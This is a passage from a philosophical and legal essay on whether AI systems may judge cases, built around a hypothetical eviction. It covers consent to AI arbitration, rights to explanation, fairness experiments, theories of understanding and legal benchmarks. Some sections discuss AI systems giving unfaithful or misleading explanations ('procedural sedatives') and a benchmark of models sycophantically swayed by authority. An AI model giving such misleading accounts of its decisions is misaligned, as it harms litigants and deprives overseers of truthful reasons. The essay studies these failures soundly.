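Studies of how people feel about courts support this argument less than they seem to, because they concern people's perceptions. Lopes (2025) argues that AI judging can harm perceptions of fair procedure in ways that human judging does not. Meliniotis cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people accept losing more readily when they believe the decision-maker listened. But a patient, courteous chatbot might leave the tenant feeling better heard than a hurried judge would. Someone who cares only about perceptions should then prefer the chatbot, whereas a defender of dignity has to say that being judged by it wrongs the tenant even if she goes home satisfied.

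Equality between people may even be a reason to prefer machine judges. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems can make people freer and more equal by removing the need for officials' discretion, and with it one person's power over another. The tenant would not have to worry about a judge's mood or prejudices. *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, raises the opposite concern that automated decisions might suggest that machines rank above people, because the power to decide someone's fate implies a hierarchy.

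Sparks and Jayaram have a good point about arbitrary officials, but it works best for systems that apply fixed, public rules. In the eviction case, people chose 60 as the threshold and decided to include attendance in the data. The tenant is still subject to the choices of people she will never meet.

### Consent and the AI arbitrator

Even if people have a right to a human judge, they might be free to give it up. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the result. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025), the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, suggested that injured people might well prefer having AI set their damages to waiting two years for a similar figure from a human judge, particularly if they could still appeal to one.

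The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of arbitration, already offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that depend only on documents. Both parties must opt in. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct its summaries. It then identifies the key issues, analyses them and drafts an award. A human arbitrator edits the issues, comments on the analyses, revises the draft as needed and issues the final award. The parties never see the AI's analyses or its draft.

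The American Arbitration Association insists that the human who signs the award also decides it: "Every award remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's" (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*). Yet under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", so the human arbitrator starts from a machine's analysis, the arrangement Meliniotis fears most. He also doubts that opponents who agree on little will agree on a summary of their cases. And because the parties cannot see the draft, they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or barely changed it.

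A contract could provide for a dispute to be decided without a human. Meliniotis knows of no reported English case on this, and he thinks the courts should refuse to enforce the result. The Arbitration Act treats an arbitrator's authority as personal. Parties can also appoint an expert to settle a dispute, and the expert can be a firm of accountants, but people in the firm still do the judging.

He finds it harder to answer the argument that people should be held to what they agreed. Businesses often agree to pay interest tied to the Bank of England's base rate, whatever that turns out to be, so by this argument they should also be able to agree to pay whatever an AI system decides. He replies that the base rate is a public fact, while the AI system would be weighing the parties' rival claims. He would enforce a settlement that the parties signed after seeing the system's output, but not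 a promise made in advance to accept it.

Meliniotis objects mainly to the lack of a human author, since everyone who agrees to arbitration promises in advance to accept the decision. Two building firms with good lawyers might reasonably ask why they may give up their right to reasons but not their right to a human arbitrator. He would reply that they are asking the state to use force on their behalf, and that the state may insist on a person who answers for the decision. That is a reason for courts to be careful, but it is hard to see whom the firms would be wronging. The case for requiring an arbitrator to decide personally is much stronger when the parties have chosen a human. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI.

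Consent would be a much weaker justification for an AI judge in the eviction case. If the landlord's standard lease sent all disputes to an AI system, the tenant could refuse only by looking for another flat. Courts can also automate decisions without arbitration clauses. Meliniotis describes England's online service for money claims, where a debtor can admit the debt and ask for time to pay, and an algorithm then orders the instalments. No person makes that order, but anyone unhappy with it can ask a judge to reconsider it. The tenant's repayment offer raises a similar question, and she may care more about whether she can get a wrong answer changed than about who answers first.

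## The view that reasons must let people challenge the decision

Some philosophers and lawyers think the main question is whether people can get a wrong decision changed. They care more about what the person affected understands than about what the judge or the machine understands. In their view, a court may rule against a tenant, for example, only if she can find out why and challenge the ruling if it is mistaken.

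### Informed self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the state arrests and executes a man who never learns the charge. Its modern example is Washington, D.C., which rated its schoolteachers with a complicated, secret model and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify a measure it could not explain.

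Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules, for instance by answering a consultation on what data a scoring system may use. They also need to be able to plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected. For example, a tenant who knows that irregular payments count against her can set up a standing order. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that have far more power and knowledge than they do, and a court is one such institution. The interest supports a right to explanation only if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do and impose burdens that everyone could reasonably accept.

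Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the rule behind a decision and the reasons for thinking it right to apply it, and that it is not enough to give them some evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position do not have a father who is a lawyer, and they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or why an employer thought it relevant. The score alone would give them little basis for a challenge.

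She does not usually require decision-makers to disclose their motives for a particular decision. Her example is an Australian system that sent people notices of welfare debts. It spread their yearly income evenly over the year, so it counted seasonal workers as earning money in fortnights when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices without learning exactly how the system had handled their own case. The tenant in the eviction case could do the same if the court published the rule that a missed hearing raises a tenant's score.

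This works only if the published rule is the one the system applies. Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and she worries about simplified ones that give people an illusion of understanding. She would rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules when a high-stakes decision imposes harm, and eviction is surely such a decision.

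Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), however, argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, and mainly oppose a general right, which they consider often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. One could agree with them about most automated decisions and still think that a court owes an explanation to someone it evicts.

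### What a litigant needs from a judicial AI system

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, argue that an explanation must be specific to let people challenge AI in court. ADELE, a pilot system that helps Italian and Bulgarian judges analyse case law and predict outcomes, can describe how it works in general but not how it arrived at a particular prediction. A litigant could use that description to question whether courts should use the system at all, but it would hardly help her dispute the system's prediction about her.

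Whether the explanation must also be faithful depends on why litigants should be able to challenge a system's decisions. If the purpose is to catch errors, an unfaithful explanation is nearly worthless, because the litigant may attack factors that barely mattered. If the purpose is to respect her as a rational person who can argue her case, plausible reasons may be enough, since litigants already argue with human judges' reasons without knowing the judges' motives. If the purpose is to make her feel heard and valued, the explanation may not have to be honest.

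Metikoš and van Domselaar think respect and feeling heard matter but are not enough. A court could invite a litigant to voice her concerns and give her a friendly, readable explanation while its system kept profiling people by ethnicity. They call such explanations "procedural sedatives". They conclude that explanations must be specific and faithful, and that courts must help people use them.

To get faithful explanations, Metikoš and van Domselaar want courts to use models simple enough for people to inspect directly, even if these are sometimes less accurate. They suggest that litigants who can challenge a system may correct enough of its errors to make up for the lost accuracy. They have not shown that this happens, and people who never challenge a decision would face the less accurate system without having its errors corrected. Metikoš and van Domselaar acknowledge that the requirement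 could also exclude language models from courts altogether, because people cannot directly inspect such large neural networks. This exclusion would apply whether or not the models understood the cases.

### Why a number is not a reason

Babic and colleagues would give people a right to a justification instead of an explanation. They imagine a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. An after-the-fact explanation from LIME gives him neither the real cause of his position nor a good moral reason for it. He needs reasons such as how his need for the organ and his chance of a successful transplant compare with those of other patients. They doubt that software should supply such reasons, because deciding which moral principles to apply is a human task. They don't think the patient needs to know how the algorithm works. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing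 how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because of the trials and institutions behind it.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reaches a similar view using the example of credit scoring. A bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards her rejection, or that it would have approved her at 50. She cannot become younger, and the bank still has not told her why her age should matter. In earlier research, lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which software had marked the passages that most influenced its classification. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", which complies with the law without helping anyone. He wants the bank to set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them. A judge who relies on an expert witness has to do much the same, since the judge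 cannot simply report that an expert has decided the case.

Górski is right, as are Babic and colleagues, that a number cannot justify a refusal. But the two pages in the eviction case look like the justification Górski asks for, and they conceal the missed hearing. Babic and colleagues would judge an algorithm largely by how it distributes benefits and harms, but this tenant could learn nothing about her hospital letter from excellent results across thousands of tenants. Górski says that language models could write justifications but warns that these might only seem convincing, and he is working on adding logical rules that capture experts' knowledge of the scoring system. He also accepts that an applicant who learns that a model counts her age can use this in court. She learns it from the technical explanation, and then needs the bank's justification to argue about whether age should have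 counted.

### Three explanations of one eviction

To appeal effectively, the tenant needs to know:

- which facts the court relied on, including the entries in the database, so that she can check them;
- which considerations settled the outcome;
- what the legal rule is, and why the court thinks that each consideration bears on it.

She also needs time, help, and someone with the power to change the order. Vredenburgh points out that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that the process is little use to them if they cannot tell whether to appeal.

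The court could give her a list of feature weights (arrears 31, irregular payments 14, missed hearing 33), a counterfactual ("had you attended, the order would have been suspended") or a reasoned paragraph. Each would help her find different errors.

| Error | Feature weights | Counterfactual | Reasoned paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger omits two payments | Only if the list shows the figures used | Only if it concerns the arrears | Yes, if it states the arrears |
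| The missed hearing counted against her | Yes | Yes | Only if it is faithful |
| The court misread the rule on suspension | No | No | Yes, if it sets out the rule |
| The court ignored her recovery | Perhaps, as health is not on the list | No | Usually, because it gives no answer |

She can tell from the weights that the hearing mattered, but not why. She might assume the 33 points are a lawful penalty for staying away and not think to contest them.

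The counterfactual leads her most directly to the hospital letter, but it is only one of several that may be true. Adding the two missing payments to the ledger might also have brought her score below 60, and whoever writes the explanation chooses which change to mention. The sentence sounds like advice for next time, which doesn't help someone who is losing her home now. It also slightly overstates the effect of marking attendance "yes", because the system would not have recommended eviction but the court would still have had to decide whether to suspend the order.

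In a faithful paragraph, the reason might be that she missed the first hearing without explanation, which suggests that she will not keep to a repayment plan. She could answer that with a single letter. The two pages she received lead her to appeal on other grounds, and she might win, perhaps because page two misstates the rule on suspension. But if the appeal judge sends the case back and the court runs the system again, the score will still be 78, and the new page two will state the rule correctly.

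She would do best with all three, which a machine could easily produce. She could also check them against one another. If the counterfactual depends on the hearing but the paragraph never mentions it, even a tenant without a lawyer can see that something is wrong.

### Feeling fairly treated

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how fair people think AI judges are. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a short story about a man seeking a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The story varied at random in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. It described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

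The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing added 0.30 points, and so did a decision process that people could follow. In a second experiment, with 5,086 participants and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, a hearing added 0.29, and a process people could follow added 0.30.

These improvements also made human judges seem fairer, with no detectable difference in the size of the effect, so an AI judge offering both would still seem less fair than a human judge offering both. But in the second experiment, the two improvements together raised perceived fairness by about as much as the gap between human and AI judges. An AI judge that hears John and decides in a way he can follow should therefore seem roughly as fair as a human judge who does neither. Many real courts do neither, including those that decide cases on the papers in a few minutes.

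Chen and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggested that the gap came more from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether it understood John or gave him a voice. This weakens the claim that the public insists on being understood by a human being. But the participants were reading about somebody else's case, and they did so before language models could hold a convincing conversation about it. John's "hearing" before the algorithm consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, instead studied attitudes to human and automated punishers through a game in which players contribute to a common pot.

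The comprehensible process in these experiments was a flowchart that would show John how much each factor mattered and what would happen if one changed, but it did not give him legal reasons. Participants had to trust that the flowchart was accurate, and a false one would presumably have raised their ratings just as much. The experiments therefore measure what makes a procedure seem fair, which may have little to do with whether John could use the flowchart to get out of jail.

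### When reasons pacify or mislead

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, think that explanations of AI decisions can do people more harm than good. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, protecting the right to challenge it, respecting the autonomy of the people involved, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Giving reasons improves decisions largely because a human judge who knows in advance that she must write them takes more care. An explanation that a separate program adds after an AI has produced a score comes too late to have that effect. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations of AI decisions serve only the last purpose well, and that language models make it easier to use such explanations to manipulate people.

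This is probably too pessimistic about the right to challenge, since a true counterfactual would have pointed the tenant to her hospital letter. But the warning applies fully to the two pages. They make the order look more legitimate while making it harder to contest, so she might have been better off with no reasons, because an unexplained order would at least have prompted her to ask what had happened.

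Even faithful reasons don't help people who never respond, like most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases. Those who do respond may not have the money, time or knowledge to use them. When Indiana automated decisions on welfare, it sent people refusals for "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. Vredenburgh therefore adds free experts and advocates to the right to explanation. These helpers could also notice patterns that no single tenant would see. For example, an adviser who met five tenants with hospital letters and high scores would soon suspect the attendance entry. Metikoš and van Domselaar also say that litigants should not be the only people responsible for catching a system's errors.

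A person or system also has to hear the challenge and be able to see how the hospital letter changes the case, which takes understanding under the working definition. A court might let a system without that ability make the first decision, as long as the tenant can find its mistakes, but it could not let such a system hear her appeal.

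## What it is to understand a case, and whether AI systems do

A court would want to know whether an AI system can see how the hospital letter changes the tenant's case before letting it hear her appeal. Philosophers disagree about what that kind of understanding requires. Some think it is a grasp of how things depend on one another, which is roughly the working definition used so far. Others think it is a set of abilities, such as explaining a decision in one's own words and judging altered cases. John Searle thinks it requires knowing what words mean, and that no program can know this merely by manipulating symbols. A system might therefore understand the case on one account but not on another.

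### A clerk with the right answer

Suppose a new clerk asks an experienced judge about the file, and she tells him to suspend the order because the tenant has recovered. The clerk has the right answer and the right reason, and since the judge is reliable, he arguably knows both. In the next file the tenant's illness is chronic, but the clerk sees another hospital letter and suspends that order too.

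Learning the rule on suspension by heart would not have been enough, because he would still have had to work out what a hospital letter shows about her chances of paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a similar example from Duncan Pritchard. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but she will probably keep asking questions until she sees how the pull causes them.

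The clerk falls short on every account. He has two facts without the connection between them, and he cannot use the reason in a new case. He does know what a hospital is. Searle would point out that a sound recording, which doesn't know even that, can also recite the rule and give the right answer if someone plays it at the right moment.

The psychologist Frank Keil has argued that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. A judge's confidence that she has understood a case is therefore weak evidence that she has, and a chatbot's statement that it has understood one is even weaker evidence.

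### Grasping what depends on what

For Jonathan Kvanvig, understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. Catherine Elgin emphasises what this grasp lets people do, such as drawing new inferences and dealing with new cases. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one he has never seen. Stephen Grimm compares the grasp to a map with movable parts. Each point on the map stands for something that can vary, and arrows show what depends on what. Someone who understands can anticipate whether and how a change at one point will affect the others.

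A map of the eviction case would have arrows from the tenant's illness to the missed hearing and to her lost wages, and from the lost wages to the arrears. Her present health also affects her future wages, which affect whether she can keep up the instalments. A judge who understands the case can change "recovered" to "chronically ill" and see that the repayment plan will probably fail, while the missed hearing is as excusable as before. The scoring model has an arrow from attendance to risk, but it doesn't represent why she missed the hearing.

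Behaviour is good evidence of such a grasp but does not prove it, because the grasp is an inner state that produces the behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) that this is why people need the concept of understanding. We want to know whom to trust with unfamiliar cases, but a track record consists mostly of familiar ones, so we ask for an explanation based on principles, a prediction, a solution to a hard case or an answer to a "what if" question. We also check whether the person's mistakes follow a pattern. A judge who wrongly believes that no repayment plan may exceed a year will reject every sixteen-month plan, and tenants' lawyers will soon know what to appeal. If a system's mistakes follow no pattern, the lawyers have to check every judgment for a new mistake.

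Queloz and Beckmann also use some mathematics to explain why a machine's understanding might look unlike ours. In their account, someone who understands a subject has an internal model of its structure, M, that makes new observations less surprising. The best model is the one that minimises this sum:

L(D | M) + λL(M)

Here D stands for future observations and L for length in bits. The first term measures how much the model fails to predict, and the second measures how complicated the model is. The number λ sets how much weight simplicity gets. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded many planetary positions but could not predict the planets' movements. Johannes Kepler's three laws are short, and with a few observations they give positions that Brahe never recorded.

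People need a fairly large λ because they have to remember what they understand, demonstrate it to others and teach it. When developers reward only accurate predictions, a system is under much less pressure to keep M simple. It may develop what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. An AI system could therefore understand evictions in their sense and still be unable to explain that understanding in a reasoned decision. Judges do have reason to keep M simple, because they must show their reasoning to the person who loses.

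Language models learn about illness and rent from text, which is an odd way to learn about them, but it is not clear that this affects whether the models can understand them. Kvanvig imagines a dyslexic man who reads a history of the Comanche that is full of errors and, by luck, misreads every error as the truth. Kvanvig thinks this man could understand the subject. Pritchard and others reply that understanding has to come from a reliable source or method. A language model that grasped how the facts of a subject are connected would meet Kvanvig's standard. It might also meet his critics' standard, because it would have gained that grasp through training that rewards accurate predictions rather than by luck.

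Some philosophers doubt that understanding is very different from ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities, since you know that a traffic light is red only if you would have noticed if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa takes a similar view. If they are right, asking whether a system understands the tenant's case is much like asking whether it reliably knows why she fell behind and what would help her catch up.

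### Hills's abilities

Alison Hills describes understanding as a kind of control. You might accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how one claim supports the other. Someone who understands has that connection under control and can use it. Hills lists six abilities that make up moral understanding. In the eviction case, a judge who had them could:

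- follow a lawyer's explanation of why the hospital letter supports suspending the order;
- give that explanation to the landlord in her own words;
- conclude, on learning that the tenant has recovered and is earning again, that the court should suspend the order;
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, for instance if a strike had stopped the tenant's wages;
- work out the right reason, on learning only that the court should suspend this order;
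- work out the right reason for the outcome in the similar case.

Behaviour comes closer to settling the question here, because we naturally test an ability by asking someone to use it. The tester still has to rule out memory, since language models have learned from a great many judgments and textbooks, and a standard eviction problem may test little more than recall. Today's models can follow a lawyer's explanation and restate it for a lay reader, so the harder tests on the list are the similar and altered cases.

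In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills's list is too narrow. Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much in acquiring that ability. A judge who has been behind on her own rent may see immediately why a tenant stopped opening the landlord's letters. A language model has no such experience, but it has learned from the written accounts of many people who do. If experience matters only as a way to acquire the ability, those accounts might partly substitute for it.

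### The Chinese room

If Searle's 1980 argument is right, no such test can show whether a system understands. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out excellent answers in Chinese. If someone passed in the tenant's file, he could produce a faultless two-page judgment in the same way, without knowing that anyone was about to lose her home.

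Searle concludes that running a program can make a computer seem to understand language but cannot make it understand. He argues that the program works on the form of symbols (syntax), and that form alone does not supply meaning (semantics). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he also concludes more broadly that minds result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes his distinction between "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and "weak AI", the claim that it only simulates thought. Searle accepts that simulations can be useful for studying the mind, as they are for studying the weather.

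Searle would require a judge to know what "hospital", "rent" and "home" mean, as any human judge does. A machine's behaviour could not show that it knows this, because he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. The room would pass every test on Hills's list. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's syntax monster resembles the room, although he used it to ask what a judgment is based on.

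The best-known objection is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this begs the question, since the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man running it does not.

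The example also relies on our imagining a fairly modest rulebook. A rulebook that could handle any invented eviction case would have to reflect how illness affects wages, how wages affect rent and what a missed hearing proves. It would fill a vast library, and the man could not finish the first sentence in his lifetime. Few people have clear intuitions about a library like that. The man's ignorance is therefore a poor guide to what the whole system understands, though this does not refute Searle.

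*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) rejects Searle's distinction between simulating something and doing it, at least for reasoning. It treats reasoning shown in behaviour as a genuine kind of reasoning, and compares it with the fast, automatic thinking that people do much of the time. Reasoning seems more like addition than like weather, because simulating an addition produces a real sum, while simulating a storm produces no rain. Searle could reply that the sum means something only to the person who reads it.

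If he is right, it is hard to say what the tenant loses. By stipulation, the room answers her arguments as well as a Chinese-speaking judge would and decides as many cases correctly. That would satisfy Volokh, but not someone who thinks the tenant is entitled to a hearing from another person, because nobody in the room knows she exists.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between explaining a concept and using it. They argue that exams work because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a correct definition is usually enough to show that a person has understood. A correct definition may show very little about a system that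 can go wrong in ways no person would. They call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages.

In one study, seven language models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The study then examined how each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

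| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 27% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Fill the gap in a poem to make it a haiku | 40% |

Guessing would be wrong half the time on the classification task, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate to make guessing score 1. This is why they report 0.55 rather than the raw 0.27. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not. The researchers also had models create examples and later classify them. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%.

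These rates are out of date, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them. None of the concepts tested was legal. The method is still useful, because a court could easily be impressed by a system that states the law perfectly. In a legal version, the system would have to state the rule on suspension, sort twenty tenants by it, write a set of facts that only just satisfies it, and give the smallest change that would make those facts fail.

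### Legal tests that change the facts

Law teachers have long tested students by changing the facts of a case one at a time, and several papers from 2026 test language models in much the same way. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) pairs each case with altered versions, some of which should change the outcome and some of which should not. Both kinds are necessary because a system that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the changes that shouldn't matter, and one that reacted to every change might do well on those that should.

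The design separates four kinds of failure. In the eviction case, a system might change its answer when the tenant's nationality changes, or when someone rewrites the same facts in a different style. It might accept a weak argument when the landlord's lawyer presents it in confident legal language. Or it might fail to distinguish an important change in the statute, such as replacing "a reasonable time" with "twelve months", from a trivial one, such as renumbering a section. The twelve-month amendment is perhaps the best test of understanding, because it is invented and no judgment in the training data applies it. The tenant's sixteen-month plan would now fail, and a system that still suspended the order would be relying on what courts usually do.

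*Which Changes Matter?* also describes a system, LexGuard, in which language models propose the relevant facts and statutes, and a solver (a program that checks logical conditions) determines whether the statute applies. This should catch a model that skips a legal condition. But someone still has to turn "likely to pay within a reasonable time" into a condition the solver can check, and most of the judging in this case happens in that step.

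*PROSE* (2026) is about "guilty bias" in systems that predict criminal judgments. It uses pairs of cases that are as similar as possible, except that the accused is guilty in one and innocent in the other. The writer of each pair may change only one element of the offence, and may not use self-defence, mental disorder or any other separate defence. If the accused acted repeatedly, the change must cover every act that would be enough to convict. In a pair of theft cases, for example, a man might take a bicycle knowing that it is someone else's in one case and believing that it is his own in the other. A system that responds to a case's general resemblance to a crime would convict him in both.

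*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests whether models are too easily swayed by legal authority and how they handle changing legal standards. Some questions replace the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct", which exposes models that pick the most familiar-looking answer. Others require the model to select all the incorrect options. The test also includes subtle, misleading signals in the legal text that take several steps of reasoning to detect. A real case file may contain many such signals, some of them written by paid advocates.

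These methods work best when lawyers agree on the correct answer. There is no agreed answer to whether sixteen months is a reasonable time, but a tester could still look for incoherence by lengthening the repayment plan from six months to sixty and changing nothing else. A system that understood the standard might switch from suspension to eviction at eighteen months or at thirty, and lawyers could argue about which was better, but it should not switch back at forty. Similarly, evidence that the tenant has a secure new job should never make eviction more likely. A system could pass these checks and still be too harsh or too lenient, as some judges are.

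### Looking inside the model

A system might pass all these tests by using many shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, therefore look for understanding in the model's internal workings. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside AI models, and describe three levels of understanding.

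The most basic level of understanding is having concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of the company's models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model received the bridge's name, a description in another language or a photograph. When they turned the pattern up to ten times its usual maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. The pattern therefore responded to mentions of the bridge and also helped to produce the model's answers.

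The next level is keeping track of facts as they change. Researchers trained a small language model on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The model was never given a board or the rules, yet it learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening they had left out of its training. They could tell from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held one of the current player's discs, or held one of the opponent's. When they altered this internal record, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

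At the highest level, a model grasps a principle that unifies many facts. Another group trained a small model to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle, a method that works for every sum. The model made this shift only when the training also penalised large internal values, which favours simpler solutions, much as λL(M) does in the formula.

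Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models can have internal structures that deserve to be called understanding. The evidence is strongest for small models and closed problems. Othello, for example, is played on 64 squares with no hidden information, whereas a court never sees the whole of a tenant's life. Even the model trained on Othello seemed to fall back on shortcuts towards the end of a game.

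Large models are also what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix", in which good and crude mechanisms run at the same time and jointly produce the answer. In one study, researchers found a mechanism that correctly tracked whether an argument was logically valid, but mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one with absurd premises. Similarly, if a tenant makes a sound but unusual argument, the model might contain a mechanism that correctly connects her recovery with her future wages, but a cruder one that associates missed hearings with unreliable tenants might override it.

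An AI system's past good answers do not show which of its mechanisms will determine its answer in the next case. That is a serious reason for caution, though people use shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override a shortcut, and that people look for a few principles to cover many cases, but a judge with four minutes for each file has little time to do either.

### Hardship, and rules that misfire

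Suppose a statute requires eviction after two missed hearings, and a tenant missed both because she was in a coma. The rule presumably exists to stop tenants from ignoring the court, and applying it to her would not serve that purpose. Seeing this takes understanding in the ordinary sense, because it means grasping how the rule depends on its purpose. Whether the judge may act on that understanding is a separate question. Some legal systems would let the judge read an exception into the statute, and others would leave the problem to parliament.

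A machine that applies a rule strictly may therefore still understand that the rule misfires in the case. In the *Judge AI* experiment, which used a war-crimes appeal, the language model followed precedent even where human judges responded to a sympathetic defendant. That does not show that the model failed to recognize what was sympathetic about him. A tester would have to ask it separately what the rule was for and whether applying it in this case served that purpose.

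Weighing hardship is harder to classify. Part of it is knowing what an eviction would do to the tenant and what another sixteen months of waiting would do to a landlord who may have a mortgage to pay. The rest is giving each effect the importance it deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that genuine moral understanding involves emotional responses as well as beliefs. If so, a system that feels nothing lacks part of that understanding.

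Queloz and Beckmann take a broader view of understanding. They think Aristotle's practically wise person, who sees what a situation calls for without consulting explicit rules, also has understanding, because such a person has an internal model of what matters and when. They allow that much of this understanding may be impossible to put into words. A wise judge might see that the tenant will pay without being able to say exactly how she knows. On this view, a machine could in principle acquire the same sensitivity.

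But a good confidence trickster also has a fine sense of what matters to people, and uses it to rob them. He may know better than most judges how frightened the tenant is of losing her home. But he has no concern for her, and more understanding would not give him any. This suggests that giving hardship its proper weight depends partly on character or commitment. Croce notes that we expect morally virtuous people to do the right thing for the right reasons, and the trickster lacks the right reasons even when he happens to do some good.

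A court could require a machine to give hardship heavy weight, and could check that it does. It could do the same with an indifferent human judge, and legislatures often try to do this by statute. Tests of understanding cannot show whether the tenant is also entitled to a judge who cares what happens to her. People who think a judge must be a person will say she is entitled to one.

### What would settle the question

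No test of behaviour could satisfy Searle. He accepts that brains are machines of a kind, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might understand. On his account, to settle whether a machine understands, scientists would have to discover what in the brain produces understanding and then find the same thing in the machine. Nobody is close to doing that. Someone who accepts the systems reply can look at what the whole system does without waiting for that discovery.

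For Hills, the decisive result would be success at every ability on the list, on cases and rules that the system cannot have seen. Testers could invent a housing statute, write case files under it and change one fact at a time. The system would have to change its answer when, and only when, the new fact required it, and explain each outcome correctly. Judges make mistakes too, so the system would not have to be perfect, and human judges should take the same test under their usual time limits for comparison. If the system did at least as well on the hard files as on the routine ones, there would be little reason on this account to deny that it understands.

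On the dependence account, the system must also succeed because it has the right internal structure. Researchers could find what represents the tenant's recovery inside the system and alter only that, as they did with the Othello discs. If the system understands her case, its forecast of her wages should fall and its recommendation should move towards eviction, while its assessment of the missed hearing should stay the same. They could then restore her recovery and change the attendance entry from "no" to "yes". With the hospital letter in the file, that change should make almost no difference.

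## Whether an AI system's stated reasons show what produced its decision

The tenant has only the explanation the court gives her, which could be a list of weights, two pages of prose, or the reasoning a language model wrote before it answered. She cannot open the system and alter its internal record of her recovery, as a researcher might. How well each kind of explanation matches the basis of the decision depends a good deal on how the system produces it, so a court can learn something from the system's design before running any tests.

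### Weights for a score

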